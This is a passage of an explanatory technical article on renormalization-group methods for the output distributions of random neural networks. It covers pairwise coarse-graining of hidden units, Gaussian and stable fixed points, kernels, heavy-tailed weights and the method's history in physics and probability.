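# Renormalization-group methods for neural networks: coarse-graining hidden units to find the fixed points of the output distribution

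## Random networks, their outputs and the renormalization group

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output through layers of simple calculations. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which start at random values and change during training. The renormalization group is a method from statistical physics for studying systems with very many parts. Physicists repeatedly replace groups of variables with single summary variables and track how the probability distribution of these variables changes.

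The renormalization group applies to random networks because the output of a simple network is a sum of many random terms, and one can add these terms in stages. Adding them this way shows which distribution the output approaches as the network gets wider, how quickly it does so, and which details of the network's construction stop mattering.

### A network with one hidden layer

The simplest network that shows the effect takes in one number x and returns one number y. Between the two sits a hidden layer of N hidden units. Hidden unit i multiplies the input by a weight uᵢ, which gives the preactivation uᵢx, and then applies a fixed nonlinear function f, the activation function. (With several inputs the preactivation is a weighted sum of them all.) A second set of weights vᵢ combines the results:

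y = v₁f(u₁x) + v₂f(u₂x) + … + v_N f(u_N x) = Σ vᵢ f(uᵢx)

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a common activation function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For two hidden units with u = (0.5, −1), v = (2, 3) and input x = 1, the preactivations are 0.5 and −1. The ReLU turns them into 0.5 and 0, so the output is 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0 = 1. The number of hidden units, N, is the network's width. Larger networks pass the hidden units of one layer on to another, and the number of layers is the depth. *Finite size corrections for neural network Gaussian processes* (Antognini, 2019) introduces this notation and leaves out the constant offsets that many networks add to each preactivation, because programmers usually start them at zero.

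Initialization sets a network's weights to random values before training begins. Two networks with the same design will therefore give different outputs for the same x, and a single output gives little information about that design. The distribution of y over all possible draws of the weights, with x held fixed, is called the output distribution. It depends only on the width, the activation function, the input and the rule for drawing weights, so a theory might be able to predict it. To measure the shape of one such distribution precisely, Antognini drew 100 million networks of 128 hidden units each and recorded each network's output at x = 1.

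Statisticians had an earlier reason to study random networks. In Bayesian inference, a modeller chooses a probability distribution, the prior, before looking at any data. For a neural network, it is natural to put the prior on the weights, but individual weights have no direct meaning. Neal (1994) argued that what matters is the prior over functions implied by the prior over weights. Modellers can see what they have assumed by drawing a few dozen sets of weights from the prior and plotting the function each set produces.

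### Describing the shape of a distribution

A fair coin illustrates the four quantities used most below. Let X be +1 for heads and −1 for tails.

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The coin has mean 0 and variance 1.

The characteristic function of X is φ(k) = E[exp(ikX)], where E is the average over draws and i is the square root of −1. It is the Fourier transform of the distribution. For the coin it equals cos k. Adding independent variables multiplies their characteristic functions, so the sum of two independent coins has φ(k) = cos²k. A Gaussian (the bell curve) with mean zero and variance σ² has φ(k) = exp(−σ²k²/2).

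The nth cumulant is the coefficient of (ik)ⁿ/n! in the expansion of log φ(k) in powers of k. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance. For a variable with mean zero, the fourth is E[X⁴] − 3(E[X²])², which is 1 − 3 = −2 for the coin. Logarithms turn products into sums, so when independent variables are added, their cumulants add. The sum of two independent coins has variance 2 and fourth cumulant −4. The logarithm of the Gaussian's characteristic function has no terms beyond k², so every Gaussian cumulant after the second is zero.

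Excess kurtosis is the fourth cumulant divided by the squared variance, so multiplying X by a constant doesn't change it. One coin has excess kurtosis −2, and the sum of two coins has −4/2² = −1, which is closer to the Gaussian's 0. Positive values usually go with heavy tails, meaning occasional very large draws. A single hidden unit has a large positive excess kurtosis. If u and v are independent Gaussians with variance 1 and f is the ReLU, the contribution v f(u) at x = 1 is zero half of the time. Its variance is 1/2, its fourth cumulant is 9/2 − 3/4 = 15/4, and its excess kurtosis is 15.

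### What happens at infinite width

The distribution of one hidden unit is far from Gaussian, but the distribution of a sum of many is close to Gaussian because of the central limit theorem. If we take n independent draws from any distribution with finite variance σ², subtract the distribution's mean from each, add them up and divide by σ√n, the distribution of the result approaches the Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 as n grows.

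In a random network with independent weights, the terms vᵢ f(uᵢx) are independent draws of this kind. The variance of their sum grows in proportion to the width N, so comparing networks of different widths requires smaller output weights as N increases. Neal's lecture notes *Statistical Methods for Machine Learning and Data Mining* (2012) give the output weights a standard deviation of 4 for one hidden unit and 4/√100 = 0.4 for a hundred. With this scaling, the spread of the output stays the same as the width grows, while its shape becomes Gaussian.

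Neal's result also covers several inputs at once. As the width goes to infinity, the outputs of a single random network at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian. A random function whose values are jointly Gaussian at every finite set of inputs is called a Gaussian process. Neal published the result in a 1994 technical report, but later authors usually date it to 1996 because a revised version of the accompanying thesis came out that year as the book *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*.

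A mean and a covariance function are enough to specify a Gaussian process. The mean is zero here. The covariance function, or kernel, is the average of y(x)y(x′) over draws of the weights, and for this network it is

C(x, x′) = ω² E[f(ux) f(ux′)],

where ω² is the width times the variance of one output weight. Different hidden units contribute nothing to it jointly, since their weights are independent. But the same hidden unit receives both inputs, and this ties the two outputs together. With the ReLU, Gaussian u of variance 1 and ω² = 1, one finds C(1, 1) = 1/2, C(1, 2) = 1 and C(1, −1) = 0. The last value is zero because no single u makes both u and −u positive. In the infinitely wide network, then, a person who measures the output at x = 1 can infer the output at x = 2 (it is exactly double) and learns nothing about the output at x = −1. Generalization from one input to another depends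 entirely on such covariances.

Neal's proof established that the limit exists but did not give the kernel. In *Computing with infinite networks*, Williams derived the kernel for two activation functions. One of them is the error function, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and +1. For large inputs with many components, its kernel is close to 1 − 2θ/π, where θ is the angle between the two inputs. This expression equals 1 for inputs in the same direction, 0 for inputs at right angles and −1 for inputs in opposite directions. Williams observed that such a formula can make Bayesian prediction easier with an infinite network than with a finite one, because the weights drop out of the calculation.

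The kernel does not depend on the width. Antognini points out that a network with ten hidden units has the same covariances as an infinite one if the output weights shrink as just described. The width affects only the shape of the output distribution, which reaches its limiting form as the width goes to infinity.

The condition of finite variance matters too. A distribution is called stable if the sum of independent draws from it has the same distribution after rescaling. Apart from the Gaussian and the trivial case of a constant, all stable distributions have infinite variance. Neal found that priors built from the infinite-variance ones lead to quite different random functions.

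These results give the limit of the output distribution but not how close a real network is to it. In Williams's simulations with a single input, finite networks generally needed hundreds of hidden units to predict as well as the Gaussian process, though sometimes ten were enough. To find which effects of the individual hidden units remain at a given width, one has to follow the distribution as their contributions are added up, and physicists already had a method for doing this, the renormalization group.

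### Block spins

Physicists developed the renormalization group to study matter near a critical point. As pressure rises, water and steam at the boiling temperature become more alike, until at 218 atmospheres the difference between them vanishes. Wilson (1982), in *The Renormalization Group and Critical Phenomena*, describes drops and bubbles of every size mixed together at that point, from visible ones down to atomic dimensions. Ordinary fluid mechanics works because atomic fluctuations average out at larger scales. Near a critical point they do not, so a theorist faces an enormous number of coupled variables at once. Wilson averaged over the fluctuations one length scale at a time, starting with those of atomic size, then slightly larger ones, and so on until none remained.

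The Ising model of a magnet has a spin, +1 or −1, at each site of a grid, and neighbouring spins have lower energy when they agree. Europhysics News (1983) credits Leo Kadanoff with the block-spin transformation, which groups several neighbouring spins and treats each group as one new spin. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Renormalization Group (Conceptual)* compares the procedure to working on a digital photograph. First one makes the pixels larger by averaging over small squares. Then one shrinks the whole picture until the pixels have their old size. Finally, one corrects the contrast, which the averaging has changed. The result is a picture of the same kind with somewhat different statistics, and the same three operations can be applied to it again.

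Kadanoff assumed that the model for the blocks would look like the model for the spins with a few parameters changed. For some time it was unclear how to calculate the change, until Wilson showed a way. In awarding Wilson the 1982 Nobel Prize in physics, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences singled out two papers from 1971, according to Physics Today's *Wilson wins Nobel prize for theory of critical phenomena* (1982).

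One round of merging and rescaling, called the renormalization transformation, maps probability distributions to probability distributions. The word "group" is a little loose, because merging discards information, so the spins can't be recovered from the blocks. A fixed point is a distribution that the transformation leaves unchanged, and most of what the method can predict comes from studying distributions near one.

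To a first approximation, a small departure from a fixed point is a sum of components, and each round of coarse-graining multiplies each component by its own factor. A component is relevant if its factor is larger than one. With a factor of 1.4, for example, it grows about 29-fold in ten rounds. A component is irrelevant if its factor is smaller than one, and with a factor of 0.5, less than a thousandth of it is left after ten rounds. A component with a factor of exactly one is marginal, and this approximation cannot show whether it eventually grows or shrinks. In the magnet, the distance from the critical temperature and the strength of an outside magnetic field are relevant, so an experimenter has to tune both to reach the critical point. The many other details of the material are irrelevant, so chemically very different substances behave alike near their critical points, which physicists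 call universality.

In *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory*, Jona-Lasinio uses the renormalization group to derive the central limit theorem by placing independent random variables along a line, then repeatedly adding them in pairs and dividing each sum by √2. The Gaussian is a fixed point of that transformation.

Magnets at the critical point are harder because their spins are strongly correlated over long distances. Sums of these spins grow faster than the square root of their number, so they need a different divisor, and the limit may not be Gaussian. Away from the critical point, the difficulty disappears once the blocks are larger than the distance over which spins influence one another, because such blocks are practically independent (see the course page *Universality and the Renormalisation Group Theory of Critical Phenomena*).

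An untrained network is an easy case because its hidden units are independent by construction. Living neurons are apparently a harder one. *Coarse-graining and hints of scaling in a population of 1000+ neurons* (Meshulam, Gauthier and colleagues, 2019) describes recordings from the mouse hippocampus in which the cells with the most strongly correlated activity were paired and summed, and the process was then repeated on the sums. The distribution seemed to settle into a fixed form that was not Gaussian. Merging units therefore produces a Gaussian only if they are also independent, or close to it.

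### Which objects to merge

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, emphasize that renormalization is a general framework with no single prescribed procedure. Researchers have applied it to neural networks with at least four different objects in the role of the spins. Antognini merges the hidden units of an untrained network, where any pairing is as good as any other because all the units are independent draws from one distribution. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, also merge hidden units, 500 into 250, but in trained networks, where training has coupled them. Hidden units have no positions, so these researchers first had to construct an ordering that puts strongly coupled units next to each other. Other work treats layers as the successive stages of coarse-graining,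 an idea that Greenspan and colleagues describe as far from new. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, split the learned function into modes, the components defined by the eigenfunctions of the kernel, and remove the modes that the training data can hardly determine. *Data coarse graining can improve model performance* (2025) coarse-grains the data themselves. Peraza Coppola and colleagues argue that machine learning has no agreed notion of scale, for data or for models, and the variety of these approaches supports their point. The choice of object determines what a "scale" is, which fixed points can exist and what question the calculation answers. Merging random hidden units shows how the output distribution depends on width, while removing modes of a learned function shows how the error depends on the amount of data, so a result of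 one kind is no evidence for the other.

For the untrained network with one hidden layer, the object is the contribution vᵢ f(uᵢx) of each hidden unit. There is no grid to shrink, so of the two corrections to the photograph only the one for contrast remains. Antognini, following a textbook treatment by the physicist James Sethna, proceeds in four steps:

1. Coarse-grain: replace each pair of contributions by their sum, so that N variables become N/2.
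2. Rescale: divide each sum by √2, which restores the variance that a single contribution had before the merging.
3. Find the fixed point: look for a distribution that steps 1 and 2 together leave unchanged.
4. Linearize: start from a distribution slightly different from the fixed point and compute the factor by which one round multiplies each component of the difference.

Steps 1 and 2 make up one round. A network with 128 hidden units needs seven rounds to shrink to a single variable, since 2⁷ = 128. The seven divisions by √2 amount to one division by √128, the same factor by which Neal reduces the output weights of a network of this width.

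## Combining hidden units in pairs and restoring the variance

Let sᵢ = vᵢ f(uᵢx) be the contribution of hidden unit i to the output at input x, which Antognini treats as a fixed parameter. No two hidden units share a weight, so s₁, …, s_N are independent draws from one distribution, p. The shape of p depends on the activation function, the rule for drawing weights and x.

Adding the contributions in pairs does not change the network's output, because the order of addition doesn't matter. The N/2 sums are independent, because no hidden unit belongs to two pairs, and identically distributed, because every pair is formed the same way. The same step can therefore be repeated with N/2 variables in place of N. Unlike the blocks in a magnet, the sums do not interact, so there are no new interactions to work out after each round. The hidden units can also be paired in any order, whereas Chen and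 colleagues recompute an ordering for every trained network and every stage of training before they merge neighbours.

### What one round does to the distribution

Suppose the sum of two contributions equals s. If the first contribution is t, the second has to be s − t. Adding up the probabilities of all such combinations gives the distribution of the sum:

p′(s) = ∫ p(t) p(s − t) dt.

This operation is the convolution of p with itself. Seven rounds would require seven successive convolutions, which is laborious. The characteristic function φ(k) makes the calculation easy, because adding two independent contributions squares φ(k).

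The variance of the sum of two random variables is the sum of their variances plus twice their covariance. The two contributions are independent, so their covariance is zero and adding them doubles the variance from σ² to 2σ². The standard deviation grows by a factor of √2. It would double if the two contributions were always equal, but independent contributions often have opposite signs and partly cancel. Dividing the sum by √2 restores the variance to σ².

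In the characteristic function, dividing a variable by √2 means replacing k by k/√2. A full round of merging and rescaling therefore turns φ(k) into φ(k/√2)². Antognini writes this as an operator that takes one distribution and returns another:

R[p] = F⁻¹[φ(k/√2)²],

where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which converts a characteristic function back into a distribution. Krajewski and Martinetti (2008), in *Wilsonian renormalization, differential equations and Hopf algebras*, write the same map without Fourier transforms:

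R[p](s) = √2 ∫ p(t) p(√2 s − t) dt.

The √2 inside p accounts for the rescaling. The √2 in front keeps the total probability equal to 1, because squeezing a curve horizontally by some factor reduces the area under it by that factor.

The divisor √2 is the only one that works for a distribution with finite variance. Calvo, Cuchí and colleagues (2010), in *Generalized Central Limit Theorem and Renormalization Group*, divide the sum by an arbitrary constant a and find that each round multiplies the variance by 2/a². With a = 1.5 this factor is 0.89, and after ten rounds less than a third of the variance is left. With a = 1.3 the factor is 1.18, and ten rounds make the variance more than five times as large. Repeated without end, a larger divisor than √2 squeezes the distribution to a single point, and a smaller one spreads it out without limit. (Distributions with infinite variance need other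 divisors.)

Each round multiplies the mean by 2/a, which is √2 for the divisor that preserves the variance, so the mean stays fixed only if it is zero. If the contributions had a mean of 0.1, seven rounds would raise it to 1.13. In random networks, the contributions vᵢ f(uᵢx) have mean zero because the output weights vᵢ have mean zero and are independent of the hidden units they multiply. This holds even for the ReLU, whose own output is never negative.

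### Two examples by hand

If a network's activation function returns the sign of its input, +1 or −1, and its output weights are +1 or −1 with equal probability, then each hidden unit contributes +1 or −1 with equal probability at any nonzero input. Each contribution has variance 1 and excess kurtosis −2.

Two such contributions add up to −2, 0 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Dividing by √2 gives the values −√2, 0 and √2 with the same probabilities. The variance is 2 × 1/4 + 0 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 = 1, as before, and the excess kurtosis is −1, as already found for the sum of two coins.

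In the next round we add two draws from this new distribution and divide by √2 again. The possible results are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with probabilities 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. The variance is still 1 and the average fourth power is 2.5, so the excess kurtosis is 2.5 − 3 = −1/2. The table adds a third round. Its last column gives the characteristic function at k = 1, computed directly from cos k with the rule φ(k) → φ(k/√2)².

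| Rounds | Hidden units per variable | Possible values | Variance | Excess kurtosis | φ(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1, 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.540 |
| 1 | 2 | −√2, 0, √2 | 1 | −1 | 0.578 |
| 2 | 4 | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 1 | −1/2 | 0.593 |
| 3 | 8 | nine values from −2√2 to 2√2 | 1 | −1/4 | 0.600 |
| Gaussian | – | all numbers | 1 | 0 | 0.607 |

The excess kurtosis halves each time because adding two independent variables doubles the fourth cumulant, and dividing the sum by √2 then divides that cumulant by (√2)⁴ = 4. The variance stays the same, so the ratio of the fourth cumulant to the squared variance falls by half.

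A ReLU hidden unit with Gaussian weights starts with an excess kurtosis of 15, above the Gaussian value of zero. Its contribution is exactly zero half of the time. A pair of units gives exactly zero only if both do, which happens with probability 1/4, and this probability falls to 1/16 for four units and 1/256 for eight. The spike at zero thus nearly vanishes within three rounds, while the excess kurtosis falls more slowly, from 15 to 7.5, 3.75 and 1.875. The variance remains 1/2 throughout.

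### Rounds, widths and the size of the weights

Each round divides by √2, so after r rounds each remaining variable is the sum of 2ʳ contributions divided by √(2ʳ). This is also the output of a network with 2ʳ hidden units whose output weights are scaled by 1/√(2ʳ). The rows of the table are therefore the output distributions of networks of width 1, 2, 4 and 8. Applying R once corresponds to doubling the width, so applying it repeatedly shows how the output distribution changes with width.

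For a general width N, there are log₂N rounds, and the combined divisor is √N. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Halverson, 2026) places this factor in front of the sum, while Neal builds it into the output weights. Both choices give the same output distribution at initialization.

Software doesn't always follow this rule. Antognini's simulations used TensorFlow's default, Glorot uniform initialization, which sets the variance of a layer's weights to 2 divided by its total number of inputs and outputs. For 128 hidden units between one input and one output, that is 2/129 for both sets of weights. At x = 1 the output then has a variance of 128 × 2/129 × 1/129, or about 1/65, close to the 1/64 that Antognini gives. Under this initialization the variance of the output shrinks roughly as 2/N, whereas the 1/√N rule would keep it constant. The difference is a known constant at each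 width, so it changes the scale of the output but not the shape of its distribution. Anyone who compares raw outputs across widths has to correct for it first.

The same method works for groups of any size b. Summing b hidden units multiplies the variance by b, so dividing by √b restores it, and one round turns φ(k) into φ(k/√b)ᵇ. For example, the sum of three ±1 coins divided by √3 takes the values −√3, −1/√3, 1/√3 and √3 with probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. This distribution again has variance 1, and its excess kurtosis is −2/3. *Analogies in theoretical physics* (Jona-Lasinio, 2010) states the general rule that a round with groups of n₁ followed by a round with groups of n₂ is the same as one round with groups of n₁n₂. Merging pairs and then triples therefore gives the same distribution as merging six at once. The group size changes the size of each step but not the distribution that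 repeated rounds approach.

Pairing needs adjusting when the width is not a power of two. A hundred hidden units form 50 pairs, then 25, and then 12 pairs with one variable left over. That variable contains the contributions of four hidden units and the others contain eight, so the 13 variables no longer have the same distribution and R no longer applies. One solution is to switch to groups of five after the second round, since 100 = 2 × 2 × 5 × 5. A prime width such as 101 allows only one round, with all the hidden units in one group. In every case the final variable has the characteristic function φ(k/√N)ᴺ, which is defined for any whole number N. Antognini's formulas contain log₂N, which is about 6.64 for a hundred hidden units. The number of rounds must be whole, but the formulas remain valid because the logarithm drops out and leaves powers of N. For example, the excess kurtosis of the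 output is 1/N times that of one contribution, for any width N.

In *A note on the renormalization group approach to the Central Limit Theorem*, Ott (2023) proves that repeated pairing leads to the Gaussian, but only for the widths 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, or another sequence with a constant ratio. Ott points out that extending the proof to the remaining widths is never simpler than proving the theorem directly for all widths at once. Repeated pairing is therefore useful for seeing how the distribution changes, but it is an indirect way to prove the limit for every width.

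### Several inputs at once

The derivation so far concerns one input. To keep track of how the outputs at different inputs depend on one another, one merges whole functions. Hidden unit i contributes the function sᵢ(x) = vᵢ f(uᵢx), and a random choice of uᵢ and vᵢ fixes its value at every x simultaneously. Halverson accordingly describes the network as a sum of N independent, identically distributed functions. One round replaces two of them by

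s′(x) = [s₁(x) + s₂(x)] / √2 at every x.

A single divisor serves all inputs, because the variance doubles at each of them. If C(x, x′) is the average of s(x)s(x′) for one hidden unit, then the average after a round is

E[s′(x)s′(x′)] = ½ (E[s₁(x)s₁(x′)] + E[s₂(x)s₂(x′)] + E[s₁(x)s₂(x′)] + E[s₂(x)s₁(x′)]).

The first two terms are each C(x, x′). The last two are zero because different hidden units are independent and have mean zero. The result is ½ × 2C(x, x′) = C(x, x′), so R preserves the whole kernel, including the variance at each input. This is why the kernel does not depend on the width. The characteristic function now has one k for each input, and each round turns φ(k₁, k₂) into φ(k₁/√2, k₂/√2)².

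The dependence that the covariance does not capture does change from round to round. In the ReLU network, the outputs at 1 and −1 have zero covariance, but with a single hidden unit they are strongly dependent, since whenever one is nonzero the other must be zero. Both outputs are nonzero in half of networks with two hidden units and in more than 99% of networks with eight.

The covariance of the squares of the two outputs is a measure of this dependence. It is −1/4 for one hidden unit, −1/8 for two and −1/16 for four, or −1/(4N) for N units. A large output at 1 makes a large output at −1 a little less likely, and this effect shrinks in inverse proportion to the width. Halverson generalizes this result to any four inputs and any kind of hidden unit with independent output weights.

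Antognini's derivation applies unchanged to inputs with several components. The preactivation becomes a weighted sum, but each hidden unit still makes an independent contribution.

Each output has its own output weights, and Antognini, citing Neal, calls the outputs independent, which justifies studying one at a time. At finite width they are only uncorrelated. As *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* (2021) explains, the outputs are dependent until the width goes to infinity because they share the same hidden units. For example, in a ReLU network with one hidden unit, all the outputs are zero at the same time half of the time. For Gaussian weights and x = 1, the covariance between the squares of two outputs is 5/(4N). Antognini's result still holds for each output, but multiplying the distributions of several outputs together only approximates their joint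 distribution.

### From limit theorems to networks

Probabilists have long grouped random variables into blocks, as Jona-Lasinio remarks in the 2010 article, and the central limit theorem is the standard example. The idea of treating the block sums as successive stages of a renormalization came from physics. Jona-Lasinio recalls that Carlo Di Castro heard Kadanoff lecture on blocks of spins at a 1966 school at Brandeis University and described the lectures when he returned to Italy. Di Castro and Jona-Lasinio published a paper in 1969 that applied the renormalization equations of quantum field theory to critical points. Wilson's version followed about two years later and looked closer to Kadanoff's picture.

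The link to probability came through Freeman Dyson's hierarchical models of magnets, in which spins interact in pairs, pairs interact with pairs, and so on upwards. To get the distribution for a block from the distribution for a block of half the size, one applies R and multiplies the result by a factor that favours large totals, as Jona-Lasinio writes it in the earlier review. Without that factor, the spins are independent and only the pairing rule for random hidden units remains. In 1973 Pavel Bleher and Yakov Sinai showed that at the critical point of such a model the sums must be divided by something other than the square root of the number of spins.

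Jona-Lasinio presented the renormalization group as a branch of probability in a 1975 paper, which used the operator R for independent variables. He and Giovanni Gallavotti published a more rigorous treatment the same year, and Sinai published another in 1976. They mainly wanted limit theorems for strongly dependent variables, and used the central limit theorem as the simple case in which everything can be calculated.

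Others have since returned to the simple case. Ott reports that G. G. Hamedani and G. G. Walter proved the central limit theorem in 1984 by showing that a round of pairing brings any two suitable distributions closer together, and Sinai included a renormalization argument in a 1992 textbook. Calvo and colleagues approached the operator through random walks, where merging two steps into one and shrinking distances amounts to watching the walker from farther away. *An Application of the Renormalization Group Method to Stable Limit Laws* (2014), by Sinai and D. Li, treats sums with infinite variance. Amir's *An elementary renormalization-group approach to the Generalized Central Limit Theorem* (2019) gives a less rigorous derivation that also covers the largest of many draws.

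The central limit theorem is much older than this argument and did not need it for a proof. Ott calls the exercise a "sanity check" because a method that failed for independent variables would have little chance with dependent ones. The operator was already standard when Antognini, following Sethna's 2006 textbook, applied it to neural networks in 2019. The new element was the input x, which gives each network a family of starting distributions, one for every input, instead of the single distribution in the classical theorem.

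## Finding the output distributions that stay fixed

The ±1 contributions and the ReLU contributions both came closer to a Gaussian with every round. Solving for the fixed points shows why this happens and which other end points exist. One round with divisor a turns φ(k) into φ(k/a)², so a distribution stays fixed if

φ(k) = φ(k/a)² for every k.

With ψ(k) = log φ(k), the condition becomes ψ(k) = 2ψ(k/a), so dividing k by a must halve ψ. If ψ(k) is proportional to |k|^α, dividing k by a divides ψ by a^α, so the condition holds when a^α = 2, or a = 2^(1/α). Each value of a therefore corresponds to one power, with α = 2 for a = √2 and α = 1 for a = 2.

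### Finite variance

Suppose that a single contribution has mean zero and finite variance σ². For small k, its characteristic function is then close to 1 − σ²k²/2. After r rounds with divisor a, it has become

φ(k/a^r)^(2^r) ≈ exp(−(2/a²)^r σ²k²/2).

With a = √2, the factor (2/a²)^r is 1 for every r, and the limit is exp(−σ²k²/2), the characteristic function of the Gaussian with variance σ². A larger a shrinks the distribution to the constant 0, whose characteristic function is 1 for every k, and a smaller a spreads it out indefinitely. A fixed point with finite, nonzero variance must equal its own limit, so it has to be Gaussian.

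Calvo and colleagues reach the Gaussian by another route, through the moments mₙ = E[Xⁿ]. At a fixed point, (X₁ + X₂)/√2 has the same moments as X. Expanding the power gives

2^(n/2) mₙ = Σ C(n, i) mᵢ mₙ₋ᵢ, with i running from 0 to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of n. For n = 1 this is √2 m₁ = 2m₁, so the mean is zero. For n = 2 it is 2m₂ = 2m₂ when the mean is zero, which leaves the variance free. For n = 4 it is 4m₄ = 2m₄ + 6m₂², so m₄ = 3σ⁴. For n = 6 it is 8m₆ = 2m₆ + 30m₂m₄, so m₆ = 15σ⁶. The odd moments all vanish, because each middle term on the right contains a lower odd moment. In general m₂ₙ = σ²ⁿ(2n)!/(2ⁿn!). Putting these moments into the series for the characteristic function gives

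φ(k) = Σ (ik)²ⁿ m₂ₙ/(2n)! = Σ (−σ²k²/2)ⁿ/n! = exp(−σ²k²/2).

This route needs every moment to be finite, whereas the first needs only a finite variance. The recursion printed by Calvo and colleagues has C(2n, i) where it should have C(2n, 2i). The printed version would give m₄ = 2σ⁴, but their final formula for the moments is correct.

Antognini also finds a Gaussian fixed point but writes its transform incorrectly, as exp(−k²/(2σ²)) with a factor of 1/(√(2π)σ) in front. The variance belongs in the numerator, because a wide distribution has a narrow transform, and the factor in front has to be 1, because φ(0) is the total probability. For Antognini's simulated networks, with σ² = 1/64, the correct transform falls to 0.61 at k = 8, while the printed exponential falls to 0.61 at k = 1/8. These errors don't affect the conclusion that the fixed point is Gaussian.

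### One fixed point for every variance and every kernel

The moment equations leave σ² free, so there is a line of Gaussian fixed points, one for each variance. A round preserves the variance, so each starting distribution converges to the Gaussian with the same variance. In a network, the variance depends on the input x. For ReLU hidden units with Gaussian weights of variance 1, the rescaled output has a limiting variance of x²/2, which is 1/2 at x = 1 and 2 at x = 2.

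With several inputs x₁, …, x_m, the fixed points for a = √2 are

φ(k₁, …, k_m) = exp(−½ Σ C(xᵢ, xⱼ) kᵢkⱼ).

Replacing every k by k/√2 halves the sum in the exponent, and squaring φ restores it. This holds for any kernel C, so every kernel has its own fixed point. For the ReLU network at the inputs 1 and 2, the exponent is −(k₁ + 2k₂)²/4. It depends only on k₁ + 2k₂ because the second output is exactly twice the first. At the inputs 1 and −1, the exponent is −(k₁² + k₂²)/4, a sum of one term for each output, so the two outputs become independent in the limit.

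Universality in this setting therefore covers the shape of the output distribution and leaves out the kernel. Consider the network whose hidden units return the sign of their input and whose output weights are ±1. If we draw the output weights from a Gaussian with variance 1 instead, the kernel stays the same, and so does the limit. A different activation function usually changes the kernel, and no number of rounds removes that difference. (Adding layers does change the kernel, which is a separate calculation.)

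### Infinite variance

A distribution with infinite variance gives the rescaling step nothing to hold constant, at least not in the usual way. What a round can preserve is the tail. Suppose that for large t

P(|s| > t) ≈ T/t^α,

where T is a constant and α lies between 0 and 2. The sum of two such contributions is very large almost only when one of them is, and there are two chances for that, so the probability that the sum exceeds t is about 2T/t^α. After division by a it becomes 2T/(at)^α. This equals the original T/t^α if a^α = 2, the same relation that came out of the fixed-point equation.

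The matching symmetric fixed points are the stable distributions

φ(k) = exp(−|ck|^α), with 0 < α ≤ 2.

The scale c replaces the standard deviation as the measure of spread. At α = 2 the distribution is Gaussian with variance 2c². For α < 2, the average of |X|^q is finite only when q < α. Values of α above 2 also solve the equation but do not describe a distribution, because the second derivative of φ at k = 0 would be zero. The variance would then be zero, and only a constant has zero variance. Apart from the Gaussian, the Cauchy distribution at α = 1 is the only symmetric one with a known closed formula for its density, as Soto (2024) notes in *Wide Stable Neural Networks*.

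| α | Divisor per round | Divisor for 1,024 hidden units | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 32 | Gaussian |
| 1.5 | 1.59 | 102 | stable |
| 1 | 2 | 1,024 | Cauchy |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1,048,576 | stable |

Calvo and colleagues also give skewed solutions, in which ψ has a complex coefficient for positive k and its complex conjugate for negative k. These solutions do not arise when a network's output weights have a symmetric distribution, because each hidden unit's contribution is then symmetric too.

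The equation for pairs also allows solutions in which |k|^α is multiplied by a ripple that repeats at regular intervals of log k. Requiring the distribution to stay unchanged for groups of every size eliminates them. Bertin and Györgyi (2010), in *Renormalization flow in extreme value statistics*, let the group size vary continuously. Since the variance may be infinite, they choose the divisor to keep φ(1) equal to 1/e instead. Merging a fraction ds more units adds ψ ds to ψ, and the rescaling subtracts (k/α)ψ′ ds. These changes cancel only if kψ′ = αψ, and for symmetric distributions the solutions are the pure powers |k|^α. The same calculation gives the limiting distributions for the largest of many draws when applied to the cumulative distribution instead of the characteristic function, because taking a maximum raises the cumulative distribution to a power.

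The divisor has to suit the distribution one starts from. Calvo and colleagues consider starting distributions with φ(k) ≈ 1 − B|k|^ν near k = 0, where ν is 2 for finite variance and equals the tail exponent for heavier tails. After r rounds with divisor 2^(1/α), the exponent is

−B|k|^ν × 2^(r(1 − ν/α)).

The width of the output distribution settles to a nonzero value only if the tail exponent ν equals α, the exponent for which the divisor is chosen. If the tail is lighter (ν > α), the distribution collapses to a constant. If it is heavier (ν < α), the distribution spreads without limit, as happens when Cauchy contributions are divided by the usual √2.

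### The Cauchy distribution, with divisor 2

The standard Cauchy distribution has density 1/(π(1 + s²)) and characteristic function e^(−|k|). With a = 2, one round gives (e^(−|k|/2))² = e^(−|k|), so the average of two independent Cauchy draws has the same distribution as a single draw, as does the average of a million.

A network's output distribution can stay exactly the same as the number of hidden units N changes. If each hidden unit returns the sign of its preactivation and the output weights are independent standard Cauchy draws, every unit's contribution to the output is a standard Cauchy variable at any nonzero input. The sum of N contributions divided by N is then also standard Cauchy, whether N is 1 or 1,000,000. Half of such networks have an output between −1 and 1, and about 6.3% have an output with absolute value above 10. Dividing by √N instead would make the typical size of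 the output grow in proportion to √N.

Contributions with quite different initial distributions can reach the same fixed point. Let s have a random sign and a size that exceeds t with probability 1/t for every t ≥ 1, so s is never between −1 and 1. Near k = 0 the characteristic function of s is about 1 − (π/2)|k|, so repeated rounds with divisor 2 lead to a Cauchy distribution with scale π/2. The gap in the middle fills in, but the tail is still 1/t for large t, just as the variance stays the same in the Gaussian case.

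### Networks with heavy-tailed weights

Neal observed in the 1990s that as a network's width grows, every weight drawn from a Gaussian distribution becomes negligible, while some weights drawn from a non-Gaussian stable distribution keep a significant size and can represent "hidden features".

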